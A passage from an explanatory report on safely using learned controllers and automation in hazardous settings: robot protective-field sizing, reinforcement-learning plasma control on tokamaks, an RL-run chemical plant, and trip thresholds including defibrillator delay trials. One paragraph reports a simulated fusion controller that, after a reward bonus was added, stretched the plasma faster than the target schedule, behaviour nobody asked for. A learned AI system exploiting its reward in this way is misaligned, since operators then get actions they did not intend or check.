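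Other experimental scientists also use Bayesian optimisation. Sonker and colleagues cite work on laser wakefield accelerators, which use a laser and a plasma to accelerate particles, and on chemical synthesis.

### Tuning within limits set by operators

Some companies ask plant operators to define the safe region rather than estimating it. Amii's *How do we ensure AI makes safe choices?* (2025), a podcast summary from a Canadian research institute, describes this approach at RL Core, which uses reinforcement learning to tune water treatment plants. Before the system goes live, operators set hard limits on quantities such as chemical concentrations and pump speeds, and the AI adjusts the process within them. Revan MacQueen, an engineer at RL Core, says that some projects have become 10–20% more efficient, but the summary gives no measurements to support this.

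A few lines of ordinary code can enforce a limit on a pump's speed by rejecting any higher value. But separate limits on each setting are enough only if every combination within them is safe. Suppose a pump adds 3 grams of chlorine per minute to water flowing at 3 cubic metres per minute, which gives 1 milligram per litre. If the flow drops to 1 cubic metre per minute and the dose stays the same, the concentration triples, although both values may still be within their limits. The operators would also need to limit the ratio of dose to flow.

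Limits on concentration pose a further difficulty because the AI can control concentration only through the settings. By the time an instrument downstream detects too much chlorine, the tank may already contain hours of wrongly dosed water. The AI needs either a reliable prediction of the concentration or a limit strict enough to allow for the delay.

### How far away a robot must stop

For some settings, a formula gives the safe limit, and the AI chooses among the values that satisfy it. One example is an industrial robot that shares its workspace with people. Many such robots stop when someone enters their protective field, an area that a scanner monitors.

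The rule for sizing the field comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for people and robots working together. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), the 2025 edition of the main robot safety standard, ISO 10218, absorbed most of that guidance into its second part, which is for the companies that install robots. The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that safety around people depends on the whole application, including the workpiece and the program. An installer who changes the robot's speed or the size of its field therefore has to consider the whole application.

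Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, give the minimum radius of the field as:

R = v t + v_h (t + v/a) + v²/(2a) + C

- R is the radius of the protective field.
- v is the speed of the fastest point on the robot.
- t is the reaction time of the scanner, the control computer and the brakes.
- v_h is the speed of a person walking towards the robot. The standard ISO 13855 sets it at 1.6 metres per second.
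- a is the rate at which the robot can slow down, so v/a is the time it takes to stop once braking begins.
- C is an allowance for scanner error and for how far part of a body can enter the field before the scanner detects it.

The table shows the formula worked out for two robot speeds, with illustrative values of t = 0.2 seconds, a = 5 metres per second squared and C = 0.2 metres.

| Part of the distance | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 2 m/s |
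|---|---|---|
| Robot's travel before braking (v t) | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Person's travel until the robot stops (v_h (t + v/a)) | 0.64 m | 0.96 m |
| Robot's travel while braking (v²/(2a)) | 0.10 m | 0.40 m |
| Allowance (C) | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Minimum radius (R) | 1.14 m | 1.96 m |

The person's movement makes up the largest part of the separation distance at both robot speeds. Equipment that reacts faster reduces how far both the person and the robot move before the robot stops. Cutting the reaction time to 0.1 seconds would shorten the distance by 0.36 metres at the higher robot speed.

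The formula also works in reverse. Tonola, Faroni and colleagues (2025), in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications*, use an equivalent version to find the highest speed allowed at a given distance:

v_max = √(v_h² + (a t)² + 2a(R − C)) − a t − v_h

With the same illustrative values, a field of 1.744 metres, the "before" distance in the study by Bajrami and colleagues, allows a speed of 1.76 metres per second. A field of 1.435 metres, the "after" distance, allows 1.39 metres per second.

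### Choosing the field from where people walk

Bajrami and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation in Stuttgart, started from the fact that a smaller field can make a robot less productive. A large field lets the robot move fast, but it reaches into areas where people walk past, and anyone who enters it stops the robot. A small field causes few such stops, but the robot must move more slowly or brake harder. The best size depends on how many people pass by, which nobody knows when the robot is installed.

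The team mounted a camera in each robot's work area, or cell, and recorded several shifts. Neural networks estimated people's body positions, and the software distinguished people working at the cell from passers-by. It then replayed their recorded paths against each permitted field size, counted the stops that would have occurred, and calculated a cost:

cost = c_s × (rate of stops) + c_p × (1 − v/v_nom)

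Here v_nom is the robot's normal speed, v is the speed that the field allows, and c_s and c_p convert stops and slow running into lost production time. The program recommends the field with the lowest cost. The AI recognises people and what they are doing, and the choice of field is simple arithmetic. Nobody has to stand near a robot with an untested field for this kind of search.

In one cell, the program proposed reducing the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells in the study. With the illustrative values above, the robot would have to slow down by about a fifth to use the shorter distance, unless its brakes could decelerate it at 7.7 metres per second squared instead of 5. A shorter safety distance is therefore worthwhile only if it saves more time on stops than is lost to any slower movement. Bajrami and colleagues call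 their figures indicative because they had only two cells and confidentiality agreements prevented them from publishing the full data.

A safety engineer reviews every proposal and adds any accepted change to an updated risk assessment. The camera is not connected to the robot's controls or safety circuit, so if the software misjudges where people walk, it makes a poor recommendation but the installed protection keeps working. The companies allowed the cameras into working cells only because of this separation.

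Even so, the team could not find a third company willing to take part. Firms worried about data protection, and the two participants were reluctant to alter a safety design that had already passed its acceptance tests, because any change required a new risk assessment. Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey of German companies that install robot systems, in which 66% expected safety data to help with risk assessment, but only 32% thought it worth reassessing a cell already in operation. They conclude that a 9% gain is not enough incentive by itself.

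They propose choosing the right field before the cell goes into service, which would avoid a second assessment. But the recordings don't exist until the cell is running, and the team found that a field suited to one cell does not readily suit another. It may be more practical to start with a cautious field and plan from the outset to revise it once, so that the company budgets for the second assessment.

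### Changing the zone while the robot works

Kim and colleagues used AI closer to the robot's controls. On Neuromeka's production line, their soldering robot worked without a fence and made 108 motors in just over five hours. A laser scanner measured the space around the robot, and a neural network estimated ten times a second which parts of that space were occupied. The robot stopped if it detected something in an inner zone and slowed to 70% of normal speed if it detected something only in an outer zone.

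Both zones were fixed during the factory run. The team also designed a stop zone made of spheres that surround the robot's joints and grow as the robot speeds up. They tested it on recordings made during the production of ten motors and measured the time lost relative to a robot that never stopped or slowed down for people.

| Method | Increase in production time |
|---|---|
| Neural network with fixed zones | 9% |
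| Neural network with a speed-dependent stop zone | 11% |
| Conventional rule: stop for anything within 0.2 metres of the table | 23% |

The 9% here is lost time, whereas the 9% in the Fraunhofer study is a gain in productivity. Changing the zone during operation gave no advantage at this workstation. Kim and colleagues intend the changing zone for robots with a larger reach, where a fixed zone covering the whole working area would cause many needless stops. Most of the improvement over the conventional rule came from using the neural network and slowing down before stopping.

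This arrangement demands much more of the AI than the Fraunhofer one, because if the network fails to detect a person, it misses a hazard. Kim and colleagues describe their monitor as a research prototype and have not had it certified. Their calculation for the changing zone cautiously assumes that people move at 2 metres per second, but it allows only 0.1 seconds for the system to react. The network updates every 0.1 seconds, so if someone steps in just after an update, that whole allowance could pass before the next one begins. Each further 0.1 seconds of delay would let a person get 20 centimetres closer. Bajrami and colleagues expect adapting their own zones during operation would be considerably harder, because the camera system would have to meet the standards for safety equipment.

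### The margin that tuning removes

The main objection to tuning settings from observed behaviour is that it removes the margin that protects people when they do something unusual. A few shifts of video may not show anyone running, tripping or taking a shortcut past the robot. Something that happens once in 60 shifts has only about a 15% chance of appearing in ten shifts of video.

Bajrami and colleagues have a good reply to part of this. Their recordings influence which field the program recommends, but every candidate must satisfy the worst-case formula, which assumes someone is walking straight at the robot at 1.6 metres per second, even in places where the camera never saw anyone.

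The reply does not cover behaviour more extreme than the formula's worst case. For the illustrative robot moving at 1 metre per second, the formula requires a field of at least 1.14 metres. Fields of 1.744 and 1.435 metres both comply, but the larger one would stop the robot in time for a person running towards it at up to 3.1 metres per second, and the smaller one only for a person approaching at up to 2.3. Extra distance also compensates for worn brakes. Before accepting a smaller field, the safety engineer should find out whether the original margin was there for a reason or was just a round number.

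The worst-case formula also gives less protection if designers use less cautious values in it. In *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, Zhang, Faris and colleagues (2026) assumed a human speed of 0.8 metres per second because their experiment took place in a small workspace. Their robot was slow, but applying the same assumption to the illustrative robot at 1 metre per second would shrink the field from 1.14 to 0.82 metres. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 0.64 metres before the robot stopped, and the robot would cover 0.30 metres. They would collide, because the total of 0.94 metres is longer than the field.

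Kim and colleagues faced a similar choice over the speed of their robot in the outer zone. They calculated that at 70% of normal speed, its right arm could strike with 0.295 joules of energy. That is below the limits they used for hands, arms and torso, but nearly three times the 0.11-joule limit for the face. They considered a blow to the head unlikely because the robot works between 0.9 and 1.2 metres above the floor, below average head height. But a worker bending to pick up a dropped cable could put their head at that level. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so meeting the limit for the face means slowing to 70% × √(0.11/0.295), or about 43% of normal speed. Kim and colleagues note that this requires changing only the speed limit, without retraining. The robot would lose some production time whenever someone came near, but nobody would have to estimate how often workers bend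 down.

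## Letting a learned controller act in real time

A learned controller receives new measurements and sends new commands many times a second, unlike settings that are fixed before a run. Engineers usually train the controller in a simulator and then transfer it to the real machine. How well it works there depends heavily on how closely the simulator matched the machine.

Much of the detailed public evidence on learned real-time controllers comes from fusion, where researchers have used reinforcement learning to control real plasmas on at least four tokamaks in Switzerland, China and the United States.

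### Building the controller

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), most of them from the Luxembourg company Next Step Fusion, trained neural networks to control the plasma's shape on DIII-D. The conventional method first reconstructs the plasma's boundary from magnetic measurements, then uses PID formulas to correct any difference from the target. The networks replace both steps by converting raw magnetic signals into commands for the coils' power supplies.

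The team's simulator calculates how the plasma's shape and temperature change when the coil currents change. Each training run began from a plasma state taken from past DIII-D experiments. Two networks learned together. The actor chose the commands, and the critic predicted how much reward would follow. The actor, the only network later used on the real machine, received only the kind of noisy signals available there. The critic also received the exact plasma shape, which only a simulator can supply, and this made training about twice as fast.

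The reward combined separate scores for the plasma's boundary, its centre and its X-point, where the magnetic boundary crosses itself. Each score was 1 for a perfect match and 0.1 for an error of 8 centimetres. The rule for combining the scores r_k into one reward, R, was:

R = Σ w_k r_k, where w_k = e^(−5r_k) / Σ e^(−5r_j)

The weights w_k add up to 1, and the lowest score gets the largest weight. For example, if the scores are 0.9 and 0.3, their average is 0.6 but R is 0.33. Raising the lower score to 0.4 lifts R to 0.44, while raising the higher one to 1 does not increase R. A controller therefore cannot make up for a badly placed X-point by placing the plasma's centre perfectly.

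A reward can produce behaviour that nobody asked for. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) trained a controller in simulation to start up plasmas on EAST, a Chinese tokamak. The plasma begins against the inner wall and has to move off it. A controller that never attempted this move would have kept earning reward for a steady plasma, so the team added one point to the reward at every time step after the move. Almost every version of the trained controller then stretched the plasma much faster than the target schedule around the time of the move. Adishchev and colleagues argue that the stretching makes the move smoother. They may be right, but an engineer would want to confirm this before trying the faster stretching on a real machine.

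The simulator also has to include the equipment's limits. Subbotin and colleagues modelled the electronic switches that set the coil voltages, whose output depends on the coil current and the supply voltage as well as the command. Staff sometimes rewire DIII-D's coils between experiments, which changes these relationships, so each controller worked with only one wiring arrangement. In the EAST simulation, the network could command only current changes that the power supplies could deliver.

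Training should also include the real machine's imperfections, including measurement delay. Subbotin and colleagues added random noise matched to DIII-D's instruments and, for their first controllers, varied the plasma's starting temperature at the centre between about 12 and 58 million °C. The controller should be reliable within the range of conditions used in training, and the team expects less precise control outside it.

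Training took less than a day on a small computer cluster. The finished actor had 132 inputs, 256 units in its middle layer and 18 outputs, so each set of commands needed about 38,000 multiplications. DIII-D's control computer ran the actor every 0.25 milliseconds, whereas programs that reconstruct the plasma's boundary typically take 1 to 2 milliseconds per step.

### From TCV to DIII-D

In 2022, Degrave, Felici and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a learned controller had run plasmas on TCV, a Swiss tokamak, using raw magnetic measurements. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first demonstration that reinforcement learning could operate a tokamak. In 2024, also in *Nature*, Seo, Kim and colleagues reported using reinforcement learning to avoid tearing instabilities on DIII-D. Sonker and colleagues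 tackled the same problem by choosing settings between shots.

Subbotin and colleagues tested their shape controllers at the end of other scientists' shots, so that a failure would not spoil the main experiment. The first test lasted half a second and the next lasted three seconds, although no training run had been longer than one second. During the three-second test, the team switched off the conventional fast controller that holds the plasma's height, and control was as good as before. An improved version later kept the overall shape within about 1.5 centimetres of the target and the centre within 1 centimetre. It was less accurate with the X-point, typically missing by about 4 centimetres vertically and 0.4 centimetres horizontally over 11 shots.

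DIII-D also has a system called PACMAN that lets several AI programs use the machine's instruments and controls. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes five uses of it.

| Task | What the software did | Computing time | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise pressure and form heat barriers inside the plasma | Reinforcement learning set the beam and microwave power | 0.8 ms | 50 ms |
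| Avoid tearing instabilities | A network estimated the risk, and a fixed rule re-aimed the microwaves | 0.6 ms | 10 ms |
| Suppress waves driven by fast particles | A network detected the waves, and a simple formula adjusted the beam power | 0.65 ms | About 5 ms |
| Predict bursts at the plasma's edge | A network sent warnings to another controller | 0.2 ms | 2 ms |
| Control rotation and density across the plasma | A network simplified the measurements, and an optimiser chose the heating and gas flow | 15 ms | 20 ms |

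Only the first of these used reinforcement learning to choose the commands. In the tearing and fast-particle controllers, the AI estimated what the plasma was doing, and an ordinary rule set the response. Engineers can read such a rule and adjust it without retraining the AI.

The times of 0.6 and 0.65 milliseconds cover only the computing. The mirrors that aim the microwaves take about 100 milliseconds to affect the plasma, so computing accounts for less than 1% of the response time. Rothstein and colleagues consider PACMAN unsuitable for vertical displacements, which can lead to a disruption in less than a millisecond.

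The paper describes the experiments as successful but leaves most of the detailed results to separate papers. It is therefore better evidence that the software can keep up with a working tokamak than that the software prevents instabilities.

### The EXL-50U trial

The August 2026 study by Xing and colleagues had a clear safety motive. In an earlier campaign, 38% of discharges (runs) had disrupted under the existing PID controller, mostly through vertical displacement. That controller could usually hold a plasma that rested against the wall to within millimetres, but plasmas held away from the wall commonly oscillated by about 5 centimetres.

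Xing and colleagues trained their network on a simulation of one past discharge, then compared it with conventional controllers on a simulation of another. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) in the table is a conventional controller calculated from a model of the plasma. An integral term corrects persistent errors. The accumulated error gives more weight to later errors, and lower values are better.

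| Controller | Time to settle | Accumulated error (10⁻⁵ m·s²) | Coil voltage (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 77 ms | 6.67 | 35.7 V |
| LQR | Did not settle | 96.07 | 37.7 V |
| LQR with integral term | 79 ms | 9.20 | 36.8 V |
| Learned network | 10 ms | 14.14 | 24.4 V |
| Learned network with integral term | 19 ms | 3.06 | 30.3 V |

The network alone used 32% less voltage than PID but had about twice the accumulated error. Adding an integral term cut the network's error to less than half of PID's but lost about half of the voltage saving. The same addition cut the LQR's error by 90% without any learning, so a fair test of AI must compare it with a conventional controller that engineers have also tried to improve.

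On the real machine, the network controlled the plasma's height in more than ten discharges and kept it stable during the chosen windows. For seven of them, Xing and colleagues compared two neighbouring 100-millisecond windows, the first under PID and the second under the network. Average errors were typically 1 to 5 millimetres with either controller, and the network used less voltage in all seven. If neither controller had a real advantage, the network would use less voltage in all seven less than 1% of the time. But PID always went first, so changes in the plasma could explain part of the difference, and alternating the order would show whether they do.

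The reward did not include voltage, so it did not encourage this saving in coil effort. Lower effort could help safety by leaving more voltage in reserve for a sudden displacement, but the trial did not test that.

The trial also does not show that the network causes fewer disruptions. The 38% rate comes from whole discharges in an earlier campaign, while the comparison covers only a tenth of a second, during which PID also held the plasma steady. About 29% of the earlier discharges disrupted through vertical displacement. To detect a halving of that rate at the usual statistical standards of 5% significance and 80% power, a trial would need roughly 120 complete discharges with each controller.

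### Against a well-tuned conventional controller

In a tougher comparison on DIII-D shape control, Sorokin and colleagues ran their newer network and the machine's conventional controller on the same three tasks, in a simulator they had not used for training. The conventional controller's average boundary error was 1.9 to 2.7 centimetres, against 3.4 to 4.5 for the network. Engineers had tuned the conventional controller for that kind of plasma, as engineers at a hazardous plant normally would.

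The network could work with missing sensors, whereas people must adjust DIII-D's conventional method by hand between shots when sensors fail. In each training run, Sorokin and colleagues switched off a random 30% of the magnetic sensors, on average. They then tested the network in simulation with 33 of its 114 magnetic sensors disabled, matching the real faults on DIII-D. Its average error across 120 plasma shapes was 4.1 centimetres, compared with 3.4 for a network trained specifically for those 33 faults.

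This tolerance depended on a good guess about how many sensors would fail. A network trained with 10% of sensors missing had an average error of 5.4 centimetres in the same test, while one trained with 50% missing sometimes lost the intended plasma configuration. The same sensors were missing throughout each run, so the experiment did not cover sensors failing mid-run.

So far, learning has not made control more accurate than good conventional tuning. On one machine it reduced coil effort, and on another it made control less dependent on a full set of sensors. It also saves labour, since Subbotin and colleagues reached their targets from the first discharge without further tuning. These are useful gains, but a plant with a well-tuned controller and reliable sensors has little safety reason to replace it.

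The case for a learned controller is stronger where no good formula exists. Rothstein and colleagues used AI to predict certain bursts at the plasma's edge because physicists do not yet understand them well enough to write a simple predictive model. Without such a model, a conventional controller cannot respond to the bursts early.

### How learned controllers fail

The most basic problem is that the simulator differs from the real machine. In one of Sorokin and colleagues' shots on DIII-D, the network's X-point error was 6.9 centimetres, compared with 2.8 in the independent simulator and 1.0 in the one used for training. They suggest that DIII-D's magnetic readings may contain a steady offset that engineers have already corrected for in the conventional reconstruction software. If so, bypassing that software saved time but also removed the correction, and the need for it had not been apparent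 in simulation. The plasma stayed safely in its intended configuration, but a 7-centimetre error could matter a great deal in a machine with tighter margins.

A controller can also encounter conditions that its training did not cover. Subbotin and colleagues trained their first controllers on plasmas without the extra heating that DIII-D often uses. In the three-second test, the heated plasma had a higher pressure and the network drove the coils with 15% less total current, so the plasma's outer edge moved significantly closer to the wall. Because the team could identify what the training lacked, they were able to train new controllers with temperature and density profiles measured in real plasmas, and changes in heating no longer visibly affected the plasma's position.

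In one discharge on EXL-50U, the network kept the plasma near its target while the plasma current was steady, but the plasma's height drifted and oscillated once the current began to fall, a routine part of the run. The network had not changed, but the plasma now responded differently to the same voltage. A test confined to the steady phase would have missed the problem.

Simulation can find some of these weak areas in advance. Adishchev and colleagues ran their EAST controller on 1,024 combinations of targets. For plasma currents of 200 to 300 kiloamperes, it kept the plasma in its final configuration until the end of nearly three-quarters of runs, but between 300 and 350 kiloamperes the share dropped to 28%. The team believes the hardest targets may be physically impossible to reach without extra heating. Either way, a plant should keep the controller out of that region. Subbotin and colleagues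 propose treating any state outside a controller's normal range as a failure that activates the machine's protection.

Missed deadlines are easier to prevent. A network of fixed size does the same amount of arithmetic for every command, so its computing time should vary little. An optimiser's computing time is less predictable because some problems take longer to solve than others. In DIII-D's profile controller, the network takes 4 milliseconds and the optimiser up to 10, so together they can use 14 milliseconds of each 20-millisecond cycle.

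Late measurements can cause the same problem as slow computing. PACMAN checks how old its data are, and a controller sends no command if an essential measurement is missing or invalid. Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing can be more dangerous than taking a bad action. A plasma or chemical reaction that requires constant correction therefore needs a fallback controller ready to take over.

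### Updating a conventional controller

A less drastic option is to keep the conventional controller and use AI to update it. Amorisco, Pentland and colleagues (2026) tried this on MAST-U in *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators*. Each coil affects several features of the plasma's shape, so engineers calculate virtual circuits, which are combinations of current changes that move one feature while disturbing the others as little as possible. They normally calculate these before a shot for a few expected plasma states. If the plasma departs from those states, correcting one feature starts to disturb the others.

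The team used neural networks to recalculate the virtual circuits during the shot. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Ross, Holt and colleagues (2026) had trained the networks on about 1.7 million simulated plasmas. The networks predict the plasma's shape from the coil currents and other measurements. A computer then works out how a small change in each current would alter the shape, and uses the results to calculate new virtual circuits every 5 to 5.6 milliseconds.

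The conventional controller still runs every 0.1 milliseconds using the latest virtual circuits, so a slightly late update would make control less precise without interrupting it. The machine's protection stays the same, and engineers can compare the new virtual circuits with the ones they would have calculated themselves. Before letting the networks influence a plasma, the team ran them alongside the normal controller and recorded the commands the networks would have produced.

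In the first of four live shots, the plasma kept its intended shape for the whole programmed run. In another, the system completed a difficult shape change but lost control at about 380 milliseconds, when the plasma interacted with the "nose", part of the wall at the entrance to the exhaust chamber. The simulation before the shot had not predicted this, and the controller was not directly regulating the plasma's position at that point. Amorisco and colleagues had too little machine time to compare their method systematically with the conventional one, so they do not claim that it performs better.

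Differences between the simulator and the real plant are still a problem with this design. But a bad update is easier to trace than a bad command from a network that controls everything, and engineers can go back to the precomputed virtual circuits for any feature of the shape. For a hazardous plant whose conventional controller already works, this design is a better starting point than replacing the controller.

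### A chemical plant in Japan

The best-known industrial example is FKDPP, a reinforcement-learning program that the Japanese automation company Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018. Yokogawa (2022) announced that FKDPP had controlled a plant belonging to the chemical company JSR for 35 consecutive days. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that the program had controlled a distillation column for almost a year and that ENEOS Materials, formerly JSR's synthetic rubber business, would formally adopt it.

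According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators first entered the AI's proposed values into the plant's control system by hand, and the AI controlled two valves directly only later. Digital Refining's *Yokogawa and JSR use AI to autonomously control a chemical plant*, which carries the companies' account, reports that PID and other existing automatic methods could not do the task, so staff had operated the valves themselves.

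In the 2023 announcement, the two companies claimed a 40% reduction in steam use and carbon dioxide emissions. That figure compares the AI with manual control, so it does not separate the savings due to learning from those due to simply automating the valves. An independent test would need to include the best conventional controller engineers could build for the same column. Yokogawa also sponsored a later account, Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

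A year of operation makes it credible that the program can run a real column day after day, but it is much weaker evidence about rare accidents. Even if the AI caused no dangerous failure in that year, the true rate could still be as high as about three a year at the usual 95% confidence level. The plant's separate trips therefore matter as much as before.

### Fission reactors

Nuclear power stations have used automatic safety functions for decades, but giving AI control of the reactor would be a further step. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), of the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald, write in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* that a machine sharing or taking over control of hazards such as criticality, the state of the nuclear chain reaction, "is yet to be seen". They say current automation mainly supports decisions, for example by looking for anomalies and managing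 alarms. They expect AI to gain more responsibility over time but rule out fully autonomous operation.

Their reasons include gaps in training data, the difficulty of explaining an AI's decisions and the danger of a bad handover between machine and operator. Handovers can go wrong even without AI. At Arkansas Nuclear One in the United States in 2010, an incomplete switch from automatic to manual control of a control rod let the reactor's power rise too high within about 40 seconds.

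The fusion trials are only a limited guide to controlling fission reactors. Losing a tokamak's plasma mainly threatens equipment, whereas a fission reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, and a serious failure can release radioactive material. Nobody can let a learned controller fail a few times on a working reactor to find out where its simulator was wrong, so advising operators is a more defensible first use of AI than moving the control rods.

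## Setting the point at which the machine acts

Unlike a controller that corrects a process thousands of times a second, a machine that brakes a car, shocks a heart or shuts down a plant has to determine whether to step in, often before the evidence is complete. Acting early on weak evidence causes more false trips, while waiting for strong evidence causes more missed hazards. Engineers set this balance in advance with a threshold or a delay.

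Most of the good evidence on where to set the threshold comes from automation that follows fixed rules. The heart device and the aircraft system described below contain no learned controller. Uber's test car had complex software for recognising obstacles, but engineers wrote the rule that held back its brakes.

### Weighing the two losses

Let p be the probability, given the evidence so far, that the hazard is real. Let L_false be the loss from acting when there is no hazard, and L_miss the loss from not acting when there is one. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_false, and not acting has an expected loss of p × L_miss. Acting is therefore better when p × L_miss is larger than (1 − p) × L_false, which rearranges to:

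p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

If a needless shutdown costs a plant £10,000 and a missed hazard costs £990,000 (invented figures), the machine should act when the probability of a hazard exceeds 1%. Near that threshold, about 99 in 100 shutdowns will be needless, but acting will cost no more on average than holding back. If the two losses are equal, the threshold rises to 50%. It can be higher in air defence, where a false engagement may kill a friendly crew.

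The formula assumes that acting prevents the whole loss. If acting prevents only a share e of the loss, the threshold becomes L_false / (L_false + e × L_miss). In the plant example, the threshold for an action that works half the time is about 2%. Waiting for more readings improves the estimate of p but reduces e as the time available runs out.

Every threshold implicitly puts a value on an injury, though engineers may be reluctant to do so explicitly. If a system acts when the probability of a hazard reaches 20%, its threshold implies that a missed hazard is four times as bad as a false trip. A reviewer can calculate this ratio for any threshold and ask whether anyone would defend it.

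### Why most actions can be false

A rare hazard keeps p low even when the detector is good, as with the once-a-second monitor described earlier. Take a hazard that is present in one decision out of 10,000, and a detector that catches 99% of real hazards and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the other decisions. A million decisions would turn out like this:

| | Machine acts | Machine does not act |
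|---|---|---|
| Hazard present (100) | 99 | 1 |
| No hazard (999,900) | About 1,000 | About 998,900 |

Only 9% of the machine's actions are correct, even though both of the detector's error rates are low. At ten decisions a second, a million decisions take about 28 hours, so the machine would act on a false alarm about every 100 seconds. By the cost threshold, acting on these alarms is still worthwhile if a missed hazard is more than about ten times as bad as a false trip, but few plants could keep running with false trips this frequent.

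Speed makes false actions a bigger problem because a faster machine makes more judgements. A false-alarm rate of one in a thousand is tolerable for a person who makes one judgement an hour, but not for a machine that makes ten a second, because it would raise a false alarm about every 100 seconds.

### The price of waiting

A machine can reduce its false actions by taking more readings before it decides. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to do this with the fewest readings on average. His sequential test adds up the evidence one reading at a time:

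S = Σ ln[f₁(x)/f₀(x)]

Here x is a reading, f₁(x) is how likely that reading would be if the hazard were real, and f₀(x) is how likely it would be otherwise. Readings typical of the hazard raise S, and readings typical of normal running lower it. The designer chooses α, the rate of false actions, and β, the rate of missed hazards. The machine acts when S reaches ln[(1 − β)/α] and stands down when S falls to ln[β/(1 − α)]. While S is between those values, the machine takes another reading.

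Suppose the readings have Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, a real hazard shifts their average by one standard deviation, and the sensor takes 100 readings a second. When the hazard is real, each reading adds 0.5 to S on average, which is half the square of the shift. With a miss rate of 1% and a false action in one test out of 1,000, S has to reach 6.9, which takes about 14 readings. The table also shows a weaker signal, for which each reading adds only 0.125 on average.

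| False actions | S needed to act | Mean decision, shift of 1 standard deviation | Mean decision, shift of ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.14 seconds | 0.54 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.27 seconds | 1.09 seconds |

Cutting false actions a thousandfold delays the machine's action by only 0.14 seconds, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the improvement. In the base-rate example, a false-alarm rate of one in a million would make 99% of the machine's actions correct instead of 9%. A test that always took the same number of readings would need about 30 for the looser standard and 50 for the stricter one, roughly twice the average number that Wald's test needs.

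Whether 0.14 seconds is short enough depends on the process. A car at 50 km/h covers about 2 metres in that time, but a plasma on MAST-U would be lost well before then. A better sensor can help more than waiting longer, since halving the noise cuts the decision time to a quarter.

These figures are averages, and at the stricter standard about one real hazard in twenty would take roughly half a second or longer to confirm. The test also assumes that each reading's error is independent of the last. If the machine mistakes a shadow for a wall in one camera frame, it will probably make the same mistake in the next ten, and its confidence will rise without any new evidence. This matters especially for learned detectors, whose errors tend to repeat for as long as the scene looks the same. Adding a sensor that works on a different principle helps more than taking another second of video from the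 same camera.

### Defibrillators that waited longer

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) monitors the heart's rhythm and treats dangerous rhythms with rapid pacing pulses or an electric shock. The basic rule is to treat when the heart rate has stayed above a set limit for a set time. Doctors used to choose low limits and short times. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* recounts that they believed only rapid treatment would prevent sudden death, and that they accepted more inappropriate shocks as a result.

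The MADIT-RIT trial (Moss, Schuger and colleagues, 2012) tested that belief by randomly assigning 1,500 patients to one of three settings. All the patients had the device for primary prevention, meaning they were at risk of a life-threatening rhythm but had not yet had one. The table gives the delay before treatment.

| Heart rate (beats per minute) | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
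| 170–199 | 2.5 seconds | No treatment | 60 seconds |
| 200–249 | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 250 or more | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

Over an average of 1.4 years, the rate of first inappropriate treatments was 79% lower with the high-rate setting than with the conventional one, and 76% lower with the delayed setting. Deaths from any cause were 55% lower in the high-rate group and 44% lower in the delayed group.

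The result for inappropriate treatment is solid, but the result for deaths is less certain. The delayed group is the more direct test of waiting, because the high-rate group's setting changed both the limit and the delay. The high-rate group had a clear reduction in deaths, but the delayed group's reduction fell just short of statistical significance (the 95% confidence interval ran from 70% fewer deaths to 2% more). According to Cardiovascular Business' *AHA*, a report from the conference where Moss presented the trial, the investigators noted that few patients had died and called for more research. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) also describes the findings as "hypothesis generating".

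Fewer treatments might save lives, plausibly because some treatments are unnecessary and can do harm. Appropriate treatments also fell, without any increase in adverse outcomes, and the American College of Cardiology takes this as a sign that many of the slower dangerous rhythms stop by themselves. The College also raises the possibility that the pacing pulses do harm, and the investigators suggested that patients suffered less heart damage from inappropriate treatment. If this is right, doctors had overestimated p and underestimated L_false in the threshold formula.

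Other studies support the longer wait. In ADVANCE III, another randomised trial, devices waited for 30 fast beats out of 40 instead of 18 out of 24. At 200 beats per minute, this means at least 9 seconds instead of 5.4. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports fewer inappropriate shocks and no greater risk of fainting with the longer wait. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* reports that in an earlier study, PREPARE, 9% of patients with less aggressive settings received shocks in the first year, compared with 17% under older settings. In a registry of more than 500 patients, devices were set to treat only above 220 beats per minute. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* reports that no deaths were attributed to this setting, but a registry without a comparison group can't show that the setting was the best one.

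*Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* points out that a patient whose device waits too long may lose consciousness and fall. The delayed setting in MADIT-RIT allowed for this by waiting 60 seconds at the slowest rates and only 2.5 seconds at the fastest, where blood flow is most likely to fail. Varying the delay in this way is a better model for other machines than using a single delay for every situation. The MADIT-RIT results come from patients who had never had a life-threatening rhythm. In someone who has already survived one, p is higher, and the same delay might do more harm than it prevents.

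### One second in Tempe

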